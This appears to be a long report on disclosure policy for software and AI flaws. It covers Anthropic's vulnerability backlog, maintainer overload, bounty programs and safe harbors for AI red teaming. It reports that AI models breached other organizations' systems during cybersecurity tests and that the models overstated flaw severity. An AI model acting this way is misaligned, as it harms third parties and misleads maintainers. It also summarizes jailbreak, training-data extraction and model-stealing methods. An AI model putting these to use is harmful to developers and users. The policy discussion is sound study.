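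IPinfo found a case in which a deadline did work, although it was for installing a change rather than writing one. Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting a certificate that many US university websites relied on, starting on 27 October. On 21 October, 568 of the 643 university addresses that IPinfo checked still used the certificate, but a week later only 57 did. Universities that missed the deadline would have been affected immediately, because visitors would have had trouble reaching their sites. When Project Zero publishes an unfixed flaw, by contrast, much of the harm falls on the vendor's customers.

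### A simple model of the wait

In a simple model, attackers have the same chance of finding a secret flaw every day, at a rate *r*. The chance that at least one of them finds it within *T* days is then 1 − e^(−*rT*), where *e* is about 2.718. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rate.

If attackers have a 10% chance of finding a flaw in a year, they have about a 2.6% chance of finding it in 90 days. Cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 reduces this to 0.9%, a small gain. If they have a 50% chance of finding it in 90 days, the same cut reduces this to about 21%, a much larger gain. Project Zero and Anthropic believe AI has moved many flaws from something like the first case towards the second.

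But this comparison assumes that the fix arrives when the wait ends. A vendor with a 90-day deadline might release a fix on day 60. Users count as exposed on any day when at least one attacker knows of the flaw and there is no fix. If the flaw stays secret until the fix, the expected number of exposed days is *T* − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*, which adds up each day's chance that an attacker has already found the flaw. If the finder publishes before the fix, users count as exposed every day from publication until the fix.

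| | Expected exposed days if attackers have a 10% chance per year | Expected exposed days if attackers have a 50% chance per 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day deadline, fix on day 60 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 30-day deadline, fix on day 30 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 30-day deadline, fix still on day 60 | 30 | 33 |

At the higher discovery rate, a vendor that speeds up to meet the 30-day deadline reduces its users' exposure by about nine days, while one that doesn't speed up increases it by about 21. If every vendor either finished on day 30 or still took 60 days, about 71% would have to meet the shorter deadline for it to reduce total exposure, or about 99% at the lower rate. Even at the higher rate, a vendor that only moved its fix from day 60 to day 45 would leave users worse off than if the flaw had stayed secret.

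The model is biased towards short deadlines in one respect, because it treats a flaw that one attacker knows about as if it were as dangerous as one that everybody can read about. A spy who uses a flaw quietly against a few targets may do less harm than thousands of criminals with a public description. But the model also leaves out a benefit of short deadlines. Once people know of a flaw, they may be able to protect themselves without a patch by switching off the affected feature or taking a site offline, as the Metropolitan Police did. The model also omits the patch gap, which adds to the exposure under any deadline.

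PHP2Shell shows how hard the condition can be to meet. A 30-day deadline counted from 11 August would have expired on 10 September, 41 days before the fix was ready. Even if attackers had a 50% chance of finding the flaws within 90 days, the deadline would have reduced users' exposure only if PHP had finished the fix by about 23 September, four weeks earlier than it did. Anthropic's rules would probably have allowed more time for such a complex repair. Under Project Zero's 2028 policy, PHP's maintainers would have needed one of the team's rare exceptions.

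## Whether repairs can keep pace, and what support maintainers need

A shorter deadline helps users only if the repair comes sooner, and many open-source maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle. Anthropic's public dashboard shows the backlog in unusual detail, covering flaws that Claude models found in open-source projects in the year to 2 November 2026.

### From candidate to patch

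A finding begins as an unchecked candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces. One of six outside security firms may then try to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. The table compares the November counts with those of 22 May. Most of the May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the split between the two kinds of report comes from Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, an audit by the security company VulnCheck.

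| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported flaws, twice the share in May. But the number with no known fix had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Over those five months, reports grew by about 3,500 and fixes by about 530. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

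Nobody outside Anthropic has checked most of the 37,966 candidates, and some will turn out to be wrong, so dividing 629 by that total does not show that 98% of the flaws are still open. Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything the model had found. The outside firms have confirmed over 4,000 findings that do not appear among the reviewed reports. Some of these were already known or are bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says it also has many real ones it lacks the capacity to report.

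Some reports are also too recent for anyone to have acted on them. Anthropic's ledger of individual findings lists at least nine that had gone to maintainers and were dated 31 October, two days before the count. This may partly explain why the share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. The other likely explanation is that maintainers are falling behind with their mail.

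### What critics made of the figures

In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that there was "something fishy" about the data, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. In an update two weeks earlier, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic had said that the patch count was low because most reports were still within the 90-day deadline, because it was probably missing fixes released without an advisory, and because its reports were adding to the load on an already overloaded system. It said that it was withholding details to protect users.

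The first explanation now looks less plausible. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws that maintainers knew about in May, about 60% of those 1,596 flaws would still have been open in November. The true figure may be lower, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates and it can't see every silent fix. Overload probably explains much of the remaining backlog.

In June, Garrity found more specific problems with the ledger, which listed 27 fixed flaws although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. It gave CVE identifiers for only 14 of the 27, though all of them had one, and it left out CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE in the original Glasswing announcement. In several entries the patch was older than Anthropic's report, so the maintainer had evidently learned of the flaw some other way. Garrity also estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work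 through its candidates.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered Garrity directly, but later versions of the dashboard address several of these points. The list now includes CVE-2026-4747. A fix counts as a patch only if it landed after the report, and identifiers appear only once a flaw's disclosure period has ended, which could explain much of the gap between 27 and 88. However, the backlog of candidates has grown because Claude produced about 15,000 more between May and November.

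Duplicates may have distorted the figures more than any problem Garrity noticed. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many of its reports duplicated others. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) put the number of unreviewed reports at nearly 5,000 in October, but the November dashboard counts 3,225. If both figures cover the same reports, maintainers received well over a thousand that Anthropic no longer counts.

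The model also often overstated how severe flaws were. Help Net Security compares its ratings with later ones for 27 flaws that had CVE identifiers. The model had overstated 13 and understated one, and only one of its eight "critical" ratings survived. It rated a flaw in Temporal, a program that runs automated workflows, as critical, but Temporal's maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The contractors who checked 198 of the model's earlier reports had agreed with it far more often. But maintainers know how people run their software, which is hard to learn from the code. A maintainer who worked through the reports in order of the model's severity ratings would have started with some of the wrong ones.

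### Faster repairs by companies that own the code

Glasswing's partners found flaws on a much larger scale, mostly in their own products. The program added 150 organizations in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). CNA reports 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, based on a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. CNA doesn't say how many of these flaws were repaired, so we can't tell from the survey whether the partners are keeping up.

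The evidence is better from companies that use Claude Security, Anthropic's paid tool for checking one's own code. They used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference from open source largely to these companies repairing their own code, without relying on volunteers or coordinated disclosure.

Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser shows that outside reports can also lead to quick repairs. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks of work with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, which found its first flaw after 20 minutes. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw and sent Mozilla a description and a proposed patch, but by then the model had produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. A Mozilla researcher got in touch and, after discussing how each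 side worked, asked for all the findings in bulk, including any Anthropic had not confirmed.

Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity and fixed most of the reported issues in the next version, Firefox 148. It later fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos. Most of the first 112 reports did not describe vulnerabilities, which would have seriously burdened a small project. But Mozilla has professional engineers, had chosen to receive the reports, and told Anthropic which kinds of findings were worth sending.

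### Why a repair takes so long

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations. The project used to pay for vulnerability reports, and over 15% of them were real until 2025, when the share fell below 5%. AI made up many of the others, which described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. According to LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg asked people to declare their use of AI, banned some who used it and tried public shaming, but people stopped admitting that they used AI or opened new accounts. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

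The false reports largely disappeared, but the workload grew. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and that 15% to 16% of them were again real vulnerabilities. Curl was getting six or seven reports for every vulnerability, although many of the others described ordinary bugs. Maintainers can quickly reject a report that invents a function, but they can need a day to discover that no attacker could use what a detailed and technically correct report describes.

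In *The pressure*, Stenberg writes that the work on a single report includes verifying the claim, assessing its importance, writing a patch, finding out when the flaw entered the code, writing an advisory and discussing all this with the finder and the team. More than one report was arriving each day. He was already working 50-hour weeks plus late nights, and for the first time his wife raised concerns about his hours. He is luckier than many maintainers, because companies with support contracts pay for him to work on curl full time. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey.

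Other projects have the same problem. The security team of OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, used to get about nine reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people were finding the same bugs with the same tools (Help Net Security, *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026).

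Checking findings costs far more than producing them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have cost about $128,000 in engineers' time. Contrast sells security products, and half an hour is an assumption, but even at one minute per finding, the review would cost far more than the scan.

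After writing a fix, maintainers have to test that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. The fix may then have to wait for a release. For example, curl normally ships security fixes in its next scheduled version. Once released, the patch protects only the users who install it, as with PHP2Shell.

### Patches, triage and pacing

Proposed patches may save maintainers less time than expected. Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days, but that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Mozilla's engineers said three things helped them trust Anthropic's reports: small test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches. They still wrote their own fixes, but the proposed patches helped to explain the bugs.

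Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that Google's CodeMender, an AI agent that writes patches, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in 2025. These are finished repairs, so they are better evidence than a count of proposed fixes, but people still had to judge the agent's output. The number is small compared with the thousands of open flaws that Anthropic alone has reported.

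OpenAI's Patch the Planet program combines the company's models with paid experts. The company's cyber lead says it helps maintainers confirm flaws and complete the fixes. In the best-documented case, PHP2Shell, the repair took 71 days even with this help.

Outside triage saves maintainers the work they find most burdensome. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. The firms that check findings for Anthropic confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. As Help Net Security points out, these were probably not a random sample, so the rest may be less accurate. But careful triage is slow, and Anthropic calls human review the step that limits how much it can report. GitHub now makes finders do more of this work themselves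 by requiring a working proof of concept. According to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*, Google went further and stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward program on 1 October, after a rise in invalid reports.

A finder can also send reports more slowly. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to do this because they needed time to design patches, and the company says it now considers a project's existing workload before getting in touch. This keeps the queue manageable, but maintainers cannot fix the worst flaw first if it has not been reported, and an attacker may find it in the meantime.

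Curl accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, a pause Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. In *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), he called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, reviewed long-delayed improvements and remembered why they enjoyed the work. No emergency occurred, although Stenberg said he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything. A month's break is a reasonable risk for a project whose last high-severity flaw dated from October 2023, but it would be harder to defend for one with a critical flaw in its queue.

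### Free scanning

In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which regularly checks open-source projects whose maintainers ask for it and sends them the results without human review. Each report explains the suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, when possible, how to fix it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that security testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including the unreviewed ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working attack, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

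The scanner avoids some of the earlier problems because projects can pause it and unreviewed findings have no publication deadline. But Anthropic intends it for teams that already keep up with serious, verified reports and have time for more, so many of the projects that most need help are poor candidates. Infobae reports that the service had 116 applications at launch.

Free access can also help a foundation that has its own staff. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans of 230 code repositories with Claude Mythos 5 over three days in August. The foundation passed the findings to the affected projects and said that repairs were under way, but did not say how many it had completed.

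### Who pays

AI and technology companies pay for most of this support. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists the joint grants in the table. Anthropic's announcement of its program, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports its donations and the first set of credits. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports the second set. Infosecurity Magazine is the source for Lightwell, a repair service for business software.

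| Funding | Who pays | Amount | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint grants, March 2026 | Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | $12.5 million | Help for maintainers with triage and repair |
| Glasswing donations | Anthropic | $4 million | Money for open-source foundations |
| Glasswing credits | Anthropic | Up to $100 million | Use of Mythos |
| Defender Advantage Fund | Anthropic | $35 million | Use of Claude to secure open-source software |
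| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | $5 billion | Repairs, mainly for business customers |

Cash funding for open source is fairly small, and the amounts may overlap. Anthropic's $4 million includes $2.5 million for two Linux Foundation projects, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, which also manage the joint grants. AWS gave the same amount to those grants, so Anthropic's $2.5 million may well be its own share of them.

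Most of Anthropic's support consists of credits for its own models. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objects that credits don't supply maintainers and help only projects that already have people to use them. This criticism is fair, since a project with one exhausted volunteer needs another person more urgently than another scan. Nobody appears to have published how many repairs any of the grants or credits have produced.

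Lightwell employs engineers on a far larger scale, but they serve paying customers first. They repair the old version of software that a customer such as a bank is running, so the customer does not have to upgrade. Athena, a coalition led by Chainguard, gives its members privately repaired software before the flaws become public. It had processed more than 40,000 flaws by early July, though processing a flaw does not necessarily mean fixing it. Customers and members of these schemes get protection sooner than everyone else, who must wait for the original project to release a fix.

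Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June with the backing of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, is meant to help the original projects. One team will coordinate reports so that several companies don't send the same flaw to one maintainer, and Akrites promises to return fixes on the maintainer's terms. Yves-Alexis (2026) replied on a security mailing list to a critic who complained that, instead of paying maintainers, the foundation would copy their projects and make repairs without them. According to the announcement, Akrites will take over only when an important package has no active maintainer, which addresses the fear of a takeover but not the complaint about pay.

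### Whether the finder owes help with the repair

Torvalds wants people who find bugs with AI to write a patch as well. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues more broadly that AI developers must do more for the projects their models are overwhelming, and that finding flaws without considering a project's ability to respond is likely to fail. A company that can produce thousands of reports creates work for other people with little effort of its own. It also gains publicity from the number of flaws it finds, whether or not anyone fixes them.

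The main reply is that an untested patch adds to the work. A maintainer has to read it, check that it removes the cause of the flaw and breaks nothing, and may still have to write a better one. Ben Asher and colleagues had their patching tools test whether the original bug still occurred and whether the program still worked, but they could not guarantee that every patch that passed was good enough. They told maintainers to examine AI-written patches as strictly as any other outsider's. Dahlman warned in April that, in simple tests, models wrote code that was both correct and secure only about half the time. Models have improved since, but a maintainer who receives a patch from a stranger can't tell how carefully anyone checked it.

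This is a good argument against sending untested code, but a large company that finds flaws should still help. It can remove duplicates, reproduce the flaw, supply a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, and agree on a pace with the maintainer. These steps save the time that Stenberg says is hardest to find. If the company still has more confirmed flaws than a project can repair, it can pay for another engineer. Demanding all this from a student who finds one bug would be unreasonable and might discourage the student from reporting it.

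Companies that use the software have at least as much reason to pay, since they benefit from every repair. Stenberg would like more of them to buy support contracts so that curl can hire more developers. He kept supporting paying customers during curl's month without vulnerability reports. That gave worried companies a reason to buy a contract, but none did.

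## Whether software disclosure rules fit flaws in AI models

The developer of an AI model may not know what a repair would look like, whereas software maintainers do even when they fall behind. AI companies have nevertheless taken most of their rules for model flaws from software, including private reports, bounties (payments for useful reports) and sometimes the 90-day wait. These rules work well when a developer can change something specific on its own servers, but much less well when a flaw comes from the model's training or affects several companies.

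### Why a model flaw is harder to close

A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to the wrong one, so its developer can't fix a flaw by adding a missing check, as was possible in OpenBSD. The ability that causes the trouble may also be useful. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security loophole, which needs a fix, from a feature that people can misuse, which needs protection against large-scale misuse. A model that can explain how bacteria spread helps medical students, so its developer will usually try to block dangerous requests instead of removing the knowledge.

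Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) says that a model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks and that stopping them all may be infeasible. It also notes that a failure can disappear and reappear as the training changes. A finder who confirms a repair therefore can't assume that it will hold in later versions. To check, the developer would have to keep the finder's test and run it on every new version.

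When a downloadable model has a flaw, its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people already have. Some users will have trained their copies further, and the flaw may survive in those too. Waiting 90 days to disclose the flaw does not protect old copies that nobody will update, and a published attack may work on them indefinitely. The people who run these copies need a warning so that they can add their own safeguards or stop using the model.

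Model failures are also harder to reproduce, because the same request can produce different answers. Google's staff wrote that they sometimes cannot tell whether a report is wrong, whether they are testing it incorrectly, or whether the failure happens about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 37% chance of never seeing the failure, and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

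When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety flaws in March, it avoided much of this work by requiring attacks that hijack its AI agents to succeed at least half the time. The rule is easy to apply, but how often an attack works is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A hidden instruction that worked one time in a hundred would still hijack about 10,000 assistants if an attacker sent it to a million.

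The severity of a jailbreak is also hard to judge. Google observed that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so it looks harmless by a standard that counts damage to the account holder. The danger to third parties depends on what the model reveals and how easily the user could have found it elsewhere. The same jailbreak might produce rude language from one model and detailed help with a pathogen from another.

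### How researchers extracted ChatGPT's training data

In July 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities found a way to make ChatGPT repeat text it had memorized during training, which could include private information. The team recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200 (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). To confirm that the text came from training data, they compared the output with nine terabytes of text collected from the internet.

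The team discovered the flaw on 11 July, told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days before publishing, as is usual for software. It also shared its findings with the developers of the other models it had studied, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral. Older techniques could extract training data from such models, but the new attack worked on only one of the production models the team tested, ChatGPT.

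The researchers then published the attack and their measurements. They believed it was safe by then, and they wanted to warn people against using language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards. Their disclosure statement mentions no change by OpenAI, so readers cannot tell what the 90-day wait achieved. Even if OpenAI had blocked this attack completely, the memorized text would have remained in the model. One of the paper's main findings was that training a model to behave like a helpful assistant does not remove what it has memorized.

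Secrecy was also incomplete from the start. In early August, before OpenAI had received the report, several other researchers noticed the same strange behavior, and at least one posted about it. They did not realize that the text was training data, so the embargo could still hide that fact.

### How researchers recovered part of a production model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary paid access to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This exposed a small part of each model and a measure of its size that OpenAI had kept secret. For the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the size measure and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. The immediate harm was the loss of company secrets, but knowing more about a model might also make later attacks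 easier.

The team told every service it knew to be vulnerable about the attack, as well as several popular services that were not vulnerable, because a variation might work on them. OpenAI approved the extraction of its models' final layers in advance and helped confirm the results. The researchers then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the paper appeared in March 2024. The disclosure statement gives no dates, so it is unclear how long the companies had to respond. The team published the attack and possible defenses, but not the layers it had recovered.

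This case fitted the software procedure better than the ChatGPT case because the weakness was in what the interfaces revealed, and each company could change its own interface without retraining a model. Carlini and colleagues say the changes make the attack harder or more expensive, but they don't say it no longer works.

### When several developers need the warning

Many software flaws affect more than one vendor, but the organizations that distribute Linux, for example, have an established way to share embargoed reports about them. AI developers have less to rely on. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, mention an earlier team that reported a flaw in several companies' commercial language models. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

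*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes a more recent case. In late July 2026 Irregular, a company that tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered the breaches a single issue, but the companies disclosed them separately over seven weeks, with Google last. The case is not purely about a model flaw, since Irregular's tests were also a common factor in all four breaches, but it shows that telling every developer at about the same time does not ensure that they tell the public together.

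A flaw in one developer's model can also affect many companies. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that its testers had jailbroken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, using a technique that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request they tried. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter for security researchers, points out that such a flaw may affect everyone who uses the model through another company's product. It argues that existing disclosure programs were not designed for a flaw that reaches so many people.

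### A standard report and a shared coordinator

In 2025 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, bounty programs that accept many kinds of flaw, and a shared center to coordinate reports that concern several developers. The researchers have since surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and built part of what they proposed (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. The survey found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' models. Someone who wants to warn every affected developer must therefore complete several forms, and may stop after the first.

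FLARE-AI is a free tool for reporting flaws in AI models. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the finder must fill in only six fields but can fill in up to 30. The tool then produces a machine-readable report, and the finder can choose which of dozens of developers, public agencies and databases to send it to.

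Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A demonstration version of the tool is public, and several organizations have committed to connecting their systems to it. This is progress on the standard form, but the researchers have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

The coordination center is further from existing. FLARE-AI can deliver the same warning to five companies, but it does not negotiate a common publication date or check whether all five have acted. CERT/CC, one of the tool's partners, does this work for software, so developers could ask it to do more of it for models. Like Gold Eagle, such a center would be a target for thieves. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, although every recipient still has a copy.

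### What companies accept and what they pay

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that mentioned specific kinds of flaw, nine out of ten accepted reports of model theft, such as the recovery of OpenAI's final layers, but only three out of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks. Companies that excluded a kind of flaw most often said that it had no demonstrable effect on security or was expected behavior. Others said they could not reproduce or patch it.

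The table compares the programs of three large developers. OpenAI's $7,500 figure comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and its $25,000 figure from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Anthropic's figure comes from its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), and Google's from TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

| Company | Model flaws it pays for | Highest reward | Publication | Legal promise |
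|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacked agents and other harmful agent behavior; jailbreaks only in occasional private campaigns | $7,500, or $25,000 for a jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards | Possible under its public bounty rules | In 2024, covered security research and academic research on model safety |
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks that work across many requests and reveal detailed information on biological threats | $35,000 | Forbidden without consent, even after a repair | Will not sue over security research that Anthropic judges to be in good faith |
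| Google | Security flaws and abuse risks in AI products, but not jailbreaks | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Allowed after reasonable notice | In 2024, covered security research |

OpenAI pays much more for ordinary security flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports a base reward of up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical vulnerability. So a researcher who wants to earn a living has more reason to look for faulty code than for a way to make ChatGPT help with a weapon.

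A program's exact scope can be hard to determine. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google excludes prompt injection, whereas Longpre and colleagues found that it accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack. The two sources may be using the term differently, but a researcher who read the narrower description could easily give up. Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback button in its products.

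Microsoft and Meta also accept reports of AI flaws. According to Piao and colleagues, Microsoft publishes a separate severity scale for these flaws and updated its rules on AI more often than any other company they studied. Meta excludes failures that it cannot reproduce consistently.

### What a safe harbor would promise

Testing a model's safeguards often means doing what its terms of service forbid, such as asking for dangerous advice. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot judge how often this happened or whether some suspensions were justified. In the case it describes, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether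 its image generator plagiarized other people's work.

The researchers asked companies to promise a legal safe harbor and a technical one. Under the first, a company would treat research within its rules as authorized, waive any terms of service that forbid it, and not sue. Under the second, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, let them appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

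One objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that only people who followed the rules would be protected, and that they would have to justify their conduct afterwards. This is convincing for most flaws but less so for biological weapons, because nobody can take dangerous information back from someone who turns out to have lied. Longpre and colleagues also suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant, which works better in such cases.

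Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal promise beyond security to "academic model safety research", although it left the limits unclear. Anthropic offers something like a technical safe harbor, but only to people it accepts into its jailbreak program, who get free access to a model for authorized testing. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programs for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that any company can adopt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that developers promise protection by contract instead of waiting for a law.

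Adoption is still far from complete. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that companies not be the sole judges of a researcher's good faith. But Anthropic still reserves that decision for itself in its May 2026 security bounty rules, so a researcher who embarrasses the company would depend on it to judge fairly.

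### The legal risk that remains

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. An AI company could argue that a jailbreak does this. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is uncertain how courts would apply either law to someone who merely types an unusual request, and few researchers can afford to defend a lawsuit to find out.

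The worry has some basis in practice. Longpre and colleagues write that when The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI tried to have claims dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The dispute was between two large companies, but an independent researcher might reasonably take it as a warning.

Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. As *Policy Pulse* explains, the policy does not bind courts, companies that sue, or states with their own laws. It also concerns security, so research into bias or dangerous advice may fall outside it. Congress has not reformed the anti-hacking law. Researchers hope for a copyright exemption for work on the trustworthiness of AI, but the next round of exemptions does not open until October 2027.

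A company's safe harbor fills only some of these gaps. It can stop that company from suing, but it cannot bind prosecutors or another company whose service the test affected. Some tests, such as asking an image generator for child sexual abuse material, can be crimes whatever the developer has promised. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to say clearly which tests are lawful and to change the law where necessary.

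### Whether developers should keep model flaws secret

People who join Anthropic's jailbreak program must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say they took part, but they need Anthropic's express consent to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has resolved, or details of its safeguards. Anthropic says only that the agreement protects the program's confidentiality, but there is a good argument for secrecy. These jailbreaks are valuable to Anthropic precisely because they can extract detailed information about biological threats. A small change might make a resolved jailbreak work again, and knowing how the safeguards operate would help an attacker find that change.

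Google takes the opposite position and tells researchers that "we buy bugs, not silence". It can be more relaxed about disclosure because its bounty excludes jailbreaks and so covers few of the flaws that are most dangerous to publish.

Researchers object that secrecy protects one company's model while leaving other people exposed. Longpre and colleagues suggest that competition discourages developers from passing reports on to each other, so a flaw one company has repaired may remain in another's model. Users also need to know a model's weaknesses to decide what to trust it with. A hospital choosing a chatbot in 2023, for instance, would have wanted to know that ChatGPT could repeat its training data.

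Much of this conflict disappears if different people receive different details, and no working jailbreak has to be published. Other developers need the method, in confidence, so that they can test their own models. Users need to know what kind of failure occurred, which versions it affected, and how often it still occurs with the new safeguard in place.

Anthropic's agreement is hardest to defend where it affects other developers. Under its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organizations. The rules of its jailbreak program include no such promise. A participant who finds that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model would apparently need Anthropic's permission to warn that competitor. Anthropic may share the finding itself but does not commit to doing so.

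## What the public should be told after an incident, when and by whom

A jailbreak that a researcher reports privately may not have harmed anyone yet, but when a model breaks into another organization's computers, the victims can't replace stolen passwords or check their records until somebody tells them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had done this during cybersecurity tests. Each company published a first statement within a week of the discovery and later had to correct it or add a great deal to it.

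### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

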